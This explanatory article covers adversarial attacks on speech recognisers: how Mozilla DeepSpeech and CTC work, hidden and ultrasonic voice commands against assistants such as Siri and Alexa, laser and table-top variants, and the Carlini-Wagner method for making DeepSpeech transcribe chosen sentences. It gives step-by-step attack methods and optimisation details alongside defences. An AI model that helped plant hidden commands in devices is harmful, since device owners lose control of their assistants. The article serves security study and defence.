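# Adversarial attacks on Mozilla DeepSpeech and other speech recognition models

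## What is DeepSpeech, and what counts as an attack on it?

A speech recogniser is a program that turns recorded sound into text. This task is called automatic speech recognition, or ASR, and dictation software, automatic captions and voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa all depend on it. DeepSpeech is a speech recogniser that Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox web browser, released as open-source software in November 2017. Security researchers studied its trained network, which anyone could download. The best-known result is in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, where Carlini and Wagner (2018), of the University of California, Berkeley, added faint noise to ordinary recordings to make DeepSpeech transcribe them as sentences the researchers had chosen. Mozilla has since discontinued DeepSpeech, and newer recognisers such as OpenAI's Whisper have replaced it. But much of the early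 research on fooling speech recognisers is hard to understand without knowing roughly how DeepSpeech worked.

### One second of sound

DeepSpeech receives sound as a list of numbers, 16,000 for each second of audio. Each number, called a sample, is a 16-bit integer from −32,768 to 32,767 that records the height of the sound wave at one instant. An attacker who tampers with an audio file changes only these numbers.

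The program first cuts the samples into short, overlapping windows. According to *BerlinNLP*, an undated set of slides on Mozilla's system, a new 25-millisecond window (400 samples) starts every 10 milliseconds, and the program keeps every other one. That leaves one window every 20 milliseconds, or 50 a second.

Each slice then shrinks from 400 samples to 26 numbers, its mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCC features. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on voice systems, break the calculation into four steps:

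1. A Fourier transform measures how strong each frequency is within the slice.
2. A bank of filters groups the frequencies into bands, narrow for low pitches and wide for high ones, because human ears separate low pitches more finely. The bands follow the mel scale, m = 2595 · log₁₀(1 + f/700), with the frequency f in hertz. The step from 100 to 200 hertz covers 133 mels; the step from 7,000 to 7,100 hertz covers only 15.
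3. A logarithm compresses the strength of each band, since perceived loudness grows more slowly than physical intensity.
4. A cosine transform rewrites the list of band strengths as a sum of smooth curves, and the program keeps the coefficients that carry most of the information.

Engineers designed these steps by hand, and training does not change them. The steps discard much of the information in the waveform, so two recordings with quite different sample values can produce almost the same features.

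The features go into a neural network. OpenVINO's *mozilla-deepspeech-0.6.1*, a page on one version of the model, specifies that the network receives each slice together with the nine before it and the nine after it. That makes 19 × 26 = 494 numbers, with 180 milliseconds of context on either side. Mozilla's *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate* (2017), which announced the first release, describes five layers. The first three are ordinary layers that process each slice separately. The fourth is recurrent, meaning it carries a running memory from one slice to the next. It is built from LSTM (long short-term memory) cells, which have adjustable gates that control what the memory keeps. The fifth leads to the output, which gives 29 probabilities for each slice, one for each of the 26 letters, the space, the apostrophe and a special "blank". One second of sound produces a table of 50 × 29 =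 1,450 probabilities.

In the first release, the recurrent layer processed the recording in both directions, so a change to the last word could in principle affect how the first word was transcribed. Later versions used a forward-only layer, described in Mozilla's documentation page *DeepSpeech Model*, so a change could affect earlier output only through the 180 milliseconds of look-ahead.

This chain is differentiable, which matters to an attacker because software can calculate how a tiny increase or decrease in each of the 16,000 samples would change the letter probabilities at the end. Training uses this information to adjust the network's weights. An attack uses it to adjust the recording instead, leaving the weights fixed.

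### How CTC scores a phrase

A drawn-out vowel spreads over many slices of audio and a quick consonant over one or two, and the training transcripts do not mark where each letter starts. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) handles this by considering every possible timing at once.

An alignment assigns one symbol to each slice. To read it as text, one merges neighbouring repeats and then deletes the blanks, as Hannun's (2017) tutorial *Sequence Modeling With CTC* illustrates. For example, a a b – – b, where a dash marks a blank, becomes "abb". Double letters need a blank between them, or "hello" would become "helo". Since each slice supplies at most one character, a second of sound can yield at most 50.

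Take a toy recogniser with three slices and only three symbols, which gives these probabilities for some recording:

| Slice | a | b | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The probability of an alignment is the product of its three entries. Five alignments read as "ab" and five as "ba":

| Alignments of "ab" | Probability | Alignments of "ba" | Probability |
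|---|---|---|---|
| a a b | 0.084 | b b a | 0.003 |
| a b b | 0.126 | b a a | 0.002 |
| a b – | 0.036 | b a – | 0.004 |
| a – b | 0.210 | b – a | 0.005 |
| – a b | 0.042 | – b a | 0.009 |
| **Total** | **0.498** | **Total** | **0.023** |

The CTC loss of a phrase is the negative natural logarithm of its total probability, so a phrase with probability 1 would have a loss of zero. The loss is 0.70 for "ab" and 3.77 for "ba". The other 17 of the 27 possible alignments produce other outputs, the most likely of which are "b" (probability 0.223) and "a" (0.129).

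Listing every alignment is feasible for three slices, but one second of real audio has 29⁵⁰ of them, about 10⁷³. CTC instead keeps running totals for groups of alignments. After two slices of the toy example, the alignments that can still produce "ab" fall into three groups: those that have reached "a" and end on the letter (0.18), those that have reached "a" and end on a blank (0.30), and the one that has already reached "ab" (0.18). A b in the third slice produces "ab" from any of these groups, which contributes (0.18 + 0.30 + 0.18) × 0.7 = 0.462. A blank in the third slice leaves a finished "ab" unchanged and adds 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. The sum is again 0.498, but the computation grows with the length of the recording times the length of the phrase, rather than exponentially with the length of the recording.

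An attacker who wants the toy recogniser to write "ba" changes the sound until the loss for "ba" is small. If the altered recording swapped the probabilities of a and b in every slice, "ba" would have a probability of 0.498 and a loss of 0.70, and the probability of "ab" would drop to 0.023. The loss depends only on the recogniser's probabilities, so a change to the samples can lower it without making the recording sound like "ba" to a listener.

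### From probabilities to text

The last component, the decoder, turns the table of probabilities into a transcription. Greedy decoding takes the most probable symbol in each slice, then merges repeats and deletes blanks as above. In the toy example, this gives a – b, hence "ab", which is also the most probable phrase. But greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable phrase. Suppose a recording has two slices, each with a probability of 0.4 for a and 0.6 for blank. Greedy decoding picks two blanks, which gives an empty transcription with a probability of 0.36, while the three alignments of "a" have a total probability of 0.64.

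Beam search keeps a number of candidates alive as it moves through the slices and takes account of several alignments before it settles on a phrase. It also leaves room for a language model, a statistical table of which words tend to follow which. Mozilla's own illustration is a sentence that begins "the cat has tiny": the sound fits "pause" and "paws" equally well, and only the language model favours "paws". Hannun, Case and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Speech*, the paper from the Chinese company Baidu that Mozilla took as its starting point, rank a candidate text c by the sum

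Q(c) = log P(c | sound) + α · log P_LM(c) + β · (number of words in c),

where P_LM is the probability of the text according to the language model, and α and β set the weight of the language model and of sentence length. In one of their examples the network alone produced "arther n tickets for the game", and the decoder with its language model corrected this to "are there any tickets for the game".

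The formula makes some target phrases easier to produce than others. The language model gives some help to an attack whose target is everyday English and hinders one whose target is nonsense. An attack tuned to greedy decoding may also produce a slightly wrong transcript under beam search. Later versions of DeepSpeech always used beam search, with an optional language model, according to Mozilla's *CTC beam search decoder*.

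The standard measure of a speech recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. If "the cat has tiny paws" is transcribed as "the cat has tiny pause", one word out of five is wrong, so the WER is 20%. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcription can contain any number of added words. If somebody says "stop" and the transcription is "please do not stop now", there are four added words and only one word in the correct text, so the WER is 400%.

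The decoder strongly affects this number. OpenVINO's *mozilla-deepspeech-0.8.2* page, in the same model collection, lists a WER of 8.39% with one decoder and a beam of 32 candidates, and 6.13% for the same network with another decoder and a beam of 500. Any error rate for "DeepSpeech" therefore applies to a particular combination of network and decoder.

### Three systems, almost one name

Baidu published Deep Speech in 2014 and a successor a year later. *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) describes the successor. Mozilla's DeepSpeech, usually written as one word, is separate software by a different team. It follows the general design of the 2014 paper but, according to Mozilla's documentation, came to differ from it in many respects.

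| | Baidu's Deep Speech (2014) | Baidu's Deep Speech 2 (2015) | Mozilla's DeepSpeech (from 2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the network | Spectrogram | Spectrogram | MFCC features |
| Layers | Five, one recurrent | Up to 11, convolutional and recurrent | Five, one recurrent |
| Recurrent cells | Simple | Simple or gated | LSTM |
| English training speech | Over 7,000 hours | 11,940 hours | About 3,000 hours for the first release |
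| Languages | English | English and Mandarin | English; experimental Mandarin model in version 0.9 |

A spectrogram records the strength of each frequency over time, without the cosine transform that produces MFCC features. Unlike an attack on Baidu's designs, an attack on Mozilla's system has to work back through the MFCC calculation, so a result on one of the three is weak evidence about the other two. Their error rates are not comparable either. Hannun and colleagues reported 16.0% on Switchboard Hub5'00, a test set of telephone conversations, while Mozilla tested on the "clean" part of LibriSpeech, which contains recordings of people reading books aloud.

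Mozilla's team of four or five people spent a little under a year on the first release, a network of more than 120 million parameters. The announcement gave a WER of 16% without the language model in the decoder and 6.5% with it, close to the 5.83% that Amodei and colleagues had measured for human transcribers. Mozilla's release notes, *Deep Speech 0.1.0*, put the figure at 6.0% and added that the language model "included some test data", so the comparison with humans was not valid. A developer later explained in a thread on Mozilla's forum, *Benchmark results with v0.3.0?*, that the transcripts of the test recordings had been included in the language model by accident.

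Version 0.2 removed the leaked transcripts and also shrank the network so that it could transcribe speech as it came in. The error rate rose, with Mozilla reporting 11% for version 0.3.0. Mozilla's *DeepSpeech 0.6.0* reports 7.5% for that version, and Mozilla gave 5.97% for version 0.7.0. The rate then rose to 7.06% for the 0.9 series, according to Mozilla's *Releases*, possibly because the 0.9 network had extra training on speech with added noise, echo and altered pitch, which may have made it less accurate on clean recordings. Mozilla also warned that this model worked best on clear recordings in quiet surroundings and had a bias towards male American accents. If an attack paper reports only "DeepSpeech", with no version number, readers can't tell which of several rather different networks was attacked.

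Researchers still had practical reasons to work on DeepSpeech. Mozilla released the source code, the trained weights and checkpoints for further training under an open licence, and researchers could compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw audio samples. Apple, Google and Amazon offered nothing comparable for their assistants. Carlini and Wagner also regarded DeepSpeech as state of the art, so it was hard to dismiss a successful attack as one that worked only on a toy model.

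Development stopped soon afterwards. NuGet's package listing, *DeepSpeech 0.4.0-alpha.3*, dates version 0.9.0 to 2 November 2020, version 0.9.3 to 10 December and a last trial version to 19 December. A successor project, Coqui, issued its own version 0.9.3 with the same 7.06%. On 19 June 2025 Mozilla archived the code repository, Mozilla's *Project DeepSpeech*, which now carries the notice "This project is now discontinued". The old files remain readable, so others can still try to repeat an attack on a given version, which they cannot do with a commercial service that its owner updates without notice.

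### What counts as an attack

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong while a person notices little or nothing. To attack a speech recogniser, the attacker adds a signal δ, called the perturbation, to a recording x sample by sample. The sum, x + δ, is the adversarial example given to the recogniser.

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the transcription beforehand. Carlini and Wagner count a targeted attack as successful only if the output matches the chosen phrase exactly, without a single misspelling. An untargeted attack only has to cause errors. Carlini and Wagner see little use for this in speech, since an attacker gains nothing by turning "test sentence" into "test sentense". That is a fair objection if the attacker wants to give a voice assistant an order. But Abdullah and colleagues list telephone surveillance among the uses of speech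 recognition, and gibberish would be enough for someone who wants to keep a call out of a searchable archive.

A high word error rate (WER) can mean that an attack worked or that it failed, depending on which transcript is used as the reference. An untargeted attack worked if the WER is high against what the speaker said, while a targeted attack failed if the WER is high against the attacker's chosen sentence.

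Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the complete model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access at all. A service that returns letter probabilities reveals far more to a black-box attacker than one that returns only finished text. An attacker with no access can still compute an adversarial example on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target model. The attacker may feed the audio file straight into the recogniser, as in Carlini and Wagner's threat model. In an over-the-air attack, the audio must still fool the recogniser after passing through a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone.

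All of these attacks tamper with the input of a trained model. Abdullah and colleagues class them as evasion attacks, as distinct from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, and model extraction, where the attacker tries to copy the model. Hidden voice commands are also evasion attacks, but attackers typically synthesise a new sound instead of altering an existing recording, so there is no original that the sound must resemble.

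### How loud is the perturbation?

Since an adversarial example should sound like the original, every paper needs some measure of how much the attacker has added. Carlini and Wagner compare peaks. They take the largest sample value in the perturbation and the largest in the original recording, and express the ratio in decibels:

distortion = 20 · log₁₀(peak of δ / peak of x)

The result is negative when the perturbation's peak is lower than the original's, and a more negative value means a quieter perturbation. The ratio of the perturbation's peak to the original's is 10 to the power of (decibels / 20), so −20 dB means 10% and −40 dB means 1%. At −31 dB it is 2.8%, so if the loudest sample in a recording has the value 10,000, the largest change to any sample is about 280.

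Other papers report the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is 10 · log₁₀ of the ratio of the recording's energy to the perturbation's. A signal's energy is the sum of its squared samples. A higher SNR means a quieter perturbation. At an SNR of 20 dB, the recording has 100 times the energy of the perturbation, or about ten times its typical amplitude.

Distortion compares peaks, each set by a single sample, while SNR compares energy summed over all samples, so a distortion of −20 dB does not imply an SNR of 20 dB. For example, one second of speech might have 16,000 samples, a peak of 10,000 and a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,500. Adding a click that changes one sample by 1,000 gives a distortion of −20 dB and an SNR of about 45.6 dB. If a steady noise instead changes every sample by 1,000, up or down, the distortion is still −20 dB, but the SNR is only 3.5 dB. Pauses can also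 lower the SNR without changing the distortion. If the speaker then stays silent for a second while the noise continues at the same level, the noise energy doubles and the speech energy stays the same, so the SNR drops by 3 dB.

Converting one scale into the other requires the recordings themselves, because no fixed formula relates the two. Neither number is enough to tell whether a person would notice the change, because both ignore pitch and timing, and human hearing depends heavily on both. Carlini and Wagner admit that their measure may be imperfect and invite readers to listen to the examples.

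## How were the first hidden commands given to voice assistants?

The first hidden commands were new sounds that voice assistants processed as speech but that people nearby took for noise or could not hear. Researchers found two ways to make them between 2015 and 2017. Commands that sound like noise exploit the recogniser, which reduces sound to a short summary and ignores the rest. Inaudible commands exploit the microphone, which can turn ultrasound into a signal at speech frequencies before any software processes it. Fixing one weakness leaves the other, because retraining the recogniser does not change the microphone, and even a perfect microphone passes on audible noise.

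Both kinds of attack remove the same safeguard, the owner's ability to recognise a command by ear. *Cocaine Noodles* (Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) pointed out that Siri and Google Now, the assistant then on Android phones, did not distinguish their owners from strangers. If a loudspeaker in a lift orders every phone to dial a premium-rate number, the passengers notice and can cancel the call, but they probably won't if they hear only a burst of static.

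### Speech rebuilt as noise

The title "Cocaine Noodles" refers to a phrase that Google Now often misheard as "OK Google", the phrase that activates it. Vaidya and colleagues, at Georgetown University, wanted commands that were harder to understand than a similar-sounding phrase. They made them using MFCC features, which most recognisers of the time computed as their first step.

These features do not record how the energy is spread within a frequency band. In a simplified case, a band covers three neighbouring frequencies, and one sound has energies of 9, 0 and 1 at those frequencies while another has 3, 4 and 3. Both add up to 10, so the recogniser receives the same number for each. A listener may well hear the difference, because the fine pattern of frequencies gives a voice its pitch and helps people recognise it as a voice.

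The attack deliberately throws that fine pattern away:

1. The attacker records an ordinary spoken command and computes its MFCC features. Four settings control how much detail survives: the length of the slices, the step between them, the number of bands and the number of coefficients.
2. A program runs the calculation backwards, from the coefficients to the strength of each band and from there to a waveform. Since the features do not specify what the sound was like inside a band, the program has to fill the gap with noise.
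3. The attacker plays the result to the recogniser and to a person. If the recogniser fails, the attacker keeps more detail. If the person understands the command, the attacker keeps less.

The attacker does not need to know the recogniser's model, but has to guess that it uses MFCC or similar features and needs a way to test candidate commands. The attacker does all the trial and error beforehand, where the victim cannot hear it.

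Vaidya and colleagues tested five commands on a Samsung Galaxy S4 phone running Google Now, with loudspeakers about 30 centimetres away in a quiet room. Every mangled command they selected worked. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to write down what they heard, and scored the transcriptions with a version of the word error rate that counts speech sounds instead of words. For the unaltered "OK Google", more than 95% of the transcriptions were perfect. For the mangled version, the median error rate was 1, meaning as many errors as there were sounds in the phrase. Listeners did better with longer commands and familiar names. For example, more of them guessed "facebook" than the name of a lesser-known website.

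These figures describe the best of a large batch. Two of the researchers each listened to about 500 candidates and kept 105 between them, then narrowed these down further, preferring the ones that listeners found hardest to understand. The figures fairly represent what a patient attacker can do, but not how often the method works on a given phrase.

A year later, a larger team with members from Georgetown and the University of California, Berkeley, repeated the attack under harder conditions. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) placed an iPhone 6 and a Galaxy S4 about three metres from the loudspeakers in a conference room and played background recordings of a casino, a classroom, a shopping mall and applause. Both phones used Google's recogniser. The researchers counted a command as understood if a listener's transcription had the same meaning, even in different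 words.

| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, mangled | Listeners, normal | Listeners, mangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 36 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 356 of 400 | 86 of 376 |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 30 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 315 of 456 | 109 of 444 |
| "Call 911" | 36 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 283 of 324 | 246 of 260 |
| **All three** | **85%** | **60%** | **81%** | **41%** |

One command, the emergency call, raised the average to 41%. Listeners understood its mangled version better than the normal one. The average for the other two commands was 24%. Carlini and colleagues had believed that the mangled emergency call was unintelligible. They suggest that Americans are primed to recognise the phrase, and that an attacker should have other people choose among candidate recordings, since someone who already knows the command is a poor judge of whether it can be understood. The attack also failed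 beyond 3.5 metres or at a signal-to-noise ratio below 5 dB, where the phones no longer registered the sound as speech.

### Working backwards from the model

The same paper also describes a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser that several voice applications used and that contains no neural network. For each slice of sound, Sphinx computes 13 MFCC features, 13 numbers for how fast these are changing, and 13 for how fast the change itself is changing. It compares these 39 numbers with stored statistical profiles of the phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. Each phoneme has three stages, and the profile of each stage consists of eight bell-shaped distributions over the 39 numbers.

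An attacker who has these profiles no longer needs to start with a spoken command and distort it. A pronunciation dictionary gives the phonemes of the target phrase, and the profiles give the numbers that best fit each stage. Two thirds of those numbers depend on neighbouring slices, so the attacker works from left to right, using least squares to find the 13 features for each slice that best fit the numbers, given the slices already fixed. Gradient descent then searches for a waveform with those features by adjusting the samples in small steps that reduce the error. Each slice has 410 samples, but 250 overlap with the previous slice, so the attacker can adjust only the other 160 to match the 13 features. Many waveforms can match them, and the calculation does not favour those that resemble a voice.

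Carlini and colleagues removed another cue by making the commands very fast. They aimed for four slices per phoneme, compared with about a dozen in natural speech. Phoneme duration has little effect on Sphinx's output but a large effect on human comprehension.

At first these commands worked only as audio files. A loudspeaker could not reproduce the abrupt spikes in the waveform, so Sphinx failed to recognise the recorded commands. The researchers penalised spikes and then included the loudspeaker in the search. They played the sound, recorded it, shifted the target features by the amount of the error and tried again, about 50 times per slice. One command took 32 hours of unattended computation but could then be reused, at least on that loudspeaker.

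Sphinx recognised the finished command in 82 of 100 plays, from half a metre away and with almost no background noise. Listeners understood 1 of the 377 samples of the command they transcribed, compared with 230 of 310 for ordinary speech. Three quarters of those transcriptions of the command had no words in common with it. The researchers also placed a hidden command between two spoken sentences and asked listeners to transcribe the whole recording. Only 24% tried to transcribe the middle part, so most apparently did not regard it as speech.

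Transcription is a demanding test, however, and a listener who can't write down a command may still have picked up part of it. Lepori and Firestone (2020), researchers at Johns Hopkins University, used this kind of command as a case study of how people can know more about what they perceive than they can report. The figures of 41% and almost zero are also not a clean comparison of the two attacks, because Google's recogniser was a commercial service tested in a noisy room and Sphinx was an older design tested in a quiet one.

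### What the 2016 team tried as a defence

Carlini and colleagues knew of no device that defended against such commands, and they examined several possible protections.

The simplest defence is a notification, in which the device beeps, vibrates or flashes whenever it accepts a voice command. An attacker might try to cancel the beep by playing the inverse sound wave, but this is almost impossible according to a mathematical model simplified in the attacker's favour. The bigger problem is that people learn to ignore warnings. A beep is also no use when the owner is out of the room.

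A device can also ask for confirmation. If the answer is always "yes", the attacker can hide that too, so the device has to set a challenge that people can solve and machines can't. The team tried audio CAPTCHAs, distorted recordings of digits or letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. This defence gets weaker as speech recognisers improve, and Google's own recogniser perfectly transcribed more than two thirds of Google's challenges and more than half of those from another provider.

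Checking the speaker's voice seemed a more natural defense, and Google and Apple already offered some form of it. But researchers had imitated a well-known voice using ten minutes of recordings, and a device in a shared living room has to accept several people. Carlini and colleagues left open whether a hidden command could also imitate the owner's voice.

They measured two automatic defences in more detail. One is a filter that deletes a random share of the audio samples before recognition, on the theory that a mangled command is already barely recognisable and further damage will make it unrecognisable. Deleting 8% of the samples lowered recognition of normal speech by about one percentage point and recognition of mangled commands from 41.7% to 26.6%, so nearly two thirds of the commands that had worked still did. Deleting 20% lowered recognition of mangled commands to 7.5%, but it also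 lowered recognition of normal speech by 14 points. The paper's summary overstates these results when it claims that such filters effectively eliminate hidden commands while permitting normal speech.

The other defence is a classifier, a small model trained to separate normal from mangled speech. It caught 99.8% of the black-box commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones. It caught 69% of 51 white-box commands, a type absent from its training data. None of these tests included an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the sound to get past it. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that such an attack might succeed, and expected attackers to keep an advantage as long as people and machines process speech differently.

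### A command above the range of hearing

The noise in these attacks is audible. Vaidya and colleagues had assumed it must be, because recognisers discard everything outside the range of the human voice. Two papers from August 2017 avoid this problem by attacking the microphone instead. They are *DolphinAttack*, by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues at Zhejiang University in China, and *Inaudible Voice Commands*, by Song and Mittal at Princeton.

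An ideal microphone is linear, which means that its output is a scaled copy of the incoming sound. In a real microphone and its amplifier, a small squared term is added:

output = A · s(t) + B · s(t)²

Here s(t) is the incoming sound, A is the normal amplification and B is much smaller. The squared term has little effect on ordinary speech but a large effect on ultrasound, because squaring creates frequencies that the incoming sound did not contain. Song and Mittal give the example of two tones at 25 and 30 kilohertz, both above the human hearing limit of about 20 kilohertz. Squaring their sum produces a tone at the difference, 5 kilohertz, which is well within the audible range.

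To send a whole command, m(t), the attacker uses it to vary the strength of a single ultrasonic tone with frequency f. AM radio works in the same way:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

All the energy of this signal lies close to f, so nobody hears it. Since cos²(x) = ½ + ½ cos(2x), the squared term in the microphone becomes

B · s(t)² = (B/2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²) + (B/2) · (1 + m(t))² · cos(4πft)

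The last part lies around twice the ultrasonic frequency. Microphone circuits contain a low-pass filter that removes such high frequencies, and it also removes the original ultrasound, A · s(t). What remains is

(B/2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

The 1 is a constant, silent offset. The middle term is the command, now at its normal speech frequencies. The square, m(t)², is distortion, which stays small if the attacker varies the tone only moderately. For example, when m(t) peaks at 0.2, the command term peaks at 0.4 and the distortion at 0.04. The low-pass filter is meant to keep ultrasound out, but it doesn't remove the command because the microphone and amplifier have already produced an audible copy. The recogniser therefore receives ordinary speech, and the attacker doesn't have to rebuild speech features from noise.

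The copy is imperfect. Zhang and colleagues recorded the word "Hey" twice with the same phone, once from an ordinary loudspeaker and once through ultrasound, and compared the MFCC features of each recording with those of the original. The distortion was 3.1 for the audible version and 7.6 for the ultrasonic one. Recognisers can usually cope with values below 8.

They then tested 16 device models with seven recognisers, including Siri, Google Now, Alexa and the voice control of an Audi car. They counted an attempt as a success only if every word was recognised correctly. The attack worked on nearly all the models, but often only at close range. An iPhone 4s accepted commands from 175 centimetres away and an Amazon Echo from 165. The only other model with a range of more than a metre was an Apple Watch. The median range of the 15 models that accepted a command was 31 centimetres, and the car's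 was 10. Results differed widely among models running Siri, which fits the idea that the weakness is in the hardware. Background noise also affected the results. With noise at street level, an Apple Watch responded to "Hey Siri" in 90% of attempts but to a longer command in only 30%.

Song and Mittal concentrated on two devices and achieved a longer range. Their attack worked 50 times out of 50 on an Android phone three metres away and 40 times out of 50 on an Amazon Echo two metres away. Their measurements indicate why the range is hard to extend much further. Raising the loudspeaker's power 2.6-fold increased the range for the phone from 2.2 to 3.5 metres, or 1.6-fold, which is the square root of 2.6. At that rate, doubling the distance takes four times the power. Loudspeakers also have a squared term, so at high power the loudspeaker itself produces the command as audible sound, which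 people nearby can hear. Another group later reached 7.6 metres by splitting the signal among 61 loudspeakers, each too weak to leak noticeable sound.

### Speaker checks and traces in the signal

By 2017 Siri checked the speaker's voice, but only for the wake phrase. Alexa accepted its wake word from anyone. Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. Thirty-five (39%) activated it, and all 89 could give commands once Siri was activated. The rate may differ for real owners, because the test used a synthetic voice as the owner's and an old iPhone 4s. An attacker with a few recordings of the owner could also splice the wake phrase together from pieces of other words.

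The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. The iPhone 6 Plus came close in the study, rejecting every command and accepting only the wake phrase, from two centimetres away. The newer iPhone 6s and 7 Plus both accepted commands, so any protection Apple may have intended did not last. For microphones already in use, Zhang and colleagues proposed adding a circuit that detects a modulated ultrasonic signal, works out the hidden command and subtracts it.

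Software can look for traces that the conversion leaves in the recording. Zhang and colleagues found differences between genuine and attack recordings at 500 to 1,000 hertz and trained a classifier on ten clips. It correctly sorted all 14 test clips, seven genuine and seven attacks. This is encouraging but very little evidence, because a detector that catches only two in three attacks would still catch all seven about once in 17 tries. All the clips also contained the same two words, spoken by voices from two speech synthesisers.

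### Light, table tops and near-ultrasound

Later work on the microphone mostly tried to overcome the short range. Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that the tiny microphones in phones and smart speakers respond to light as if it were sound. When the brightness of a laser beam follows the waveform of a command, the microphone outputs that command as an electrical signal. They controlled many smart speakers with a beam as weak as a laser pointer's, and with a telephoto lens they did so from 110 metres, the longest distance they could safely use. The beam can pass through a closed window, but the attacker needs a clear line of sight to the microphone, so moving the device away from the window is a sensible precaution.

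Sending commands as vibration through furniture removes even the need for a line of sight. In *SurfingAttack*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2020) fixed a small ultrasonic transducer to the underside of a table and sent the command through the table top to a phone lying on it. The squared term in the microphone's response recovered the command, as it does with ultrasound in air. The attack worked on 15 of 17 phones and three of four table materials, and it worked at nine metres along a metal table. An initial command turned the volume down so far that the owner would hardly notice the assistant's replies, which a hidden microphone picked up. The attacker could then hold a conversation with the phone and, for example, have it read out a passcode from a text message. According to SciTechDaily, the team's simplest countermeasure is a tablecloth, because soft woven fabric transmits the vibration poorly.

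Zhang and colleagues had ruled out frequencies just below 20 kilohertz, partly because children can hear them. In 2023, Xia, Chen and Xu presented NUIT (Near-Ultrasound Inaudible Trojan), an attack that uses this range. Ordinary loudspeakers can produce these frequencies, so a device's own speaker can play the command to its microphone, and the attacker needs no equipment in the room.

How much manufacturers did in response is hard to establish, and the best evidence is indirect. Three years after DolphinAttack, Yan and colleagues' attack worked on phones including four iPhones and 11 with Google Assistant, so the microphone weakness was still common. Vendors had added voice checks and PINs to parts of their products, but an attacker could often get around them. Sugawara and colleagues informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and a major microphone supplier before publishing their findings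 in November 2019. They found that many systems still did not check who was speaking, and that some that asked for a PIN let an attacker keep guessing. By then, a successful attacker could unlock front doors and cars.

### What these methods could not do

All of these attackers started with a command and looked for a way to deliver it unnoticed. The commands of 2016 sounded like white noise. Carlini and colleagues left open whether anyone could make one that sounded like music, and whether their white-box method would work on recurrent neural networks, which were then replacing designs like Sphinx. The microphone attacks were silent, but they delivered ordinary speech to the recogniser, so researchers learned nothing from them about its errors. Researchers first turned an existing recording, of speech or music, into a targeted adversarial example for a neural recogniser when they attacked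 DeepSpeech.

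## How can DeepSpeech be made to write any chosen sentence?

An attacker who has the whole DeepSpeech model can treat a recording as a long list of numbers and change them a little at a time until DeepSpeech writes the sentence the attacker wants. Carlini and Wagner did this for every recording and target sentence they tried. Houdini, the best earlier attack of this kind, could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the original. In one pair of clips on Carlini and Wagner's project page, a voice says "without the dataset the article is useless", and DeepSpeech transcribes the altered copy as "okay google browse to evil dot com". In an example from the slides for their 2018 talk, DeepSpeech transcribes a remark about people staring at a table as the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*.

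### Replacing the exact condition

In this white-box attack, the attacker starts with a recording x and a target phrase t and feeds the altered file straight into the recogniser. The task is to find the quietest perturbation δ that produces exactly the target:

minimise the distortion of δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t

Here C stands for the whole recogniser, from samples to finished text. The altered samples must also stay within the 16-bit range.

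The condition C(x + δ) = t can't guide gradient descent, the obvious tool here, which adjusts all the samples in small downhill steps. A transcription either matches the target or doesn't, and a tiny change to the samples nearly always leaves the transcription the same, so there is no slope to follow. If six letters are wrong, the condition doesn't indicate how to change the samples to correct even one.

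Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the condition with a penalty that changes smoothly. For an image classifier this is simple, because the network gives one probability per label and the attacker can push up the probability of the wanted label. DeepSpeech gives probabilities only for single letters, so Carlini and Wagner use the CTC loss, which scores the whole target phrase. The task becomes:

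minimise distortion of δ + c · CTC loss of t

The constant c sets how much the attack cares about the transcription compared with the loudness of the noise.

The CTC loss penalty is an imperfect substitute for requiring the right transcription. A loss of zero guarantees that the transcription is right, but it can be right long before the loss reaches zero. In one example that Carlini and Wagner plotted, the transcription was correct only once the loss was below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so DeepSpeech can output the target sentence even when its probability is tiny, as long as every other sentence is less likely. An attack that keeps lowering the loss after the transcription is correct still produces a valid adversarial example, but the added noise is louder than necessary.

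### The search itself

Distortion in decibels depends only on the largest change to any sample, which makes it hard to minimize with gradient descent. If the two largest changes are 500 at one sample and 499 at another, the penalty applies only to the first. The next step might reduce the first to 498 but raise the second to 501, and the search can alternate between them indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner's earlier paper on image classifiers, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), describes the same problem.

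The solution was to split the job between two terms:

minimise |δ|² + c · CTC loss of t, subject to distortion of δ ≤ τ

The first term, |δ|², is the sum of the squared changes to all the samples, so it penalizes changes to any of them. This term alone would allow a few loud spikes in an otherwise quiet perturbation, so the cap τ limits the change to any single sample.

The attack then runs as follows:

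1. It starts with a high cap, which leaves room for a loud perturbation.
2. It computes the two terms and their slope with respect to every sample, and adjusts all the samples slightly.
3. When it finds a solution under the current cap, it lowers the cap and continues from there.
4. It stops when it can no longer find a solution under the cap, or after 5,000 iterations.

The search starts with a high loudness limit because a loud solution is easier to find than a quiet one, and each solution is a good starting point for the next round, which has a lower limit.

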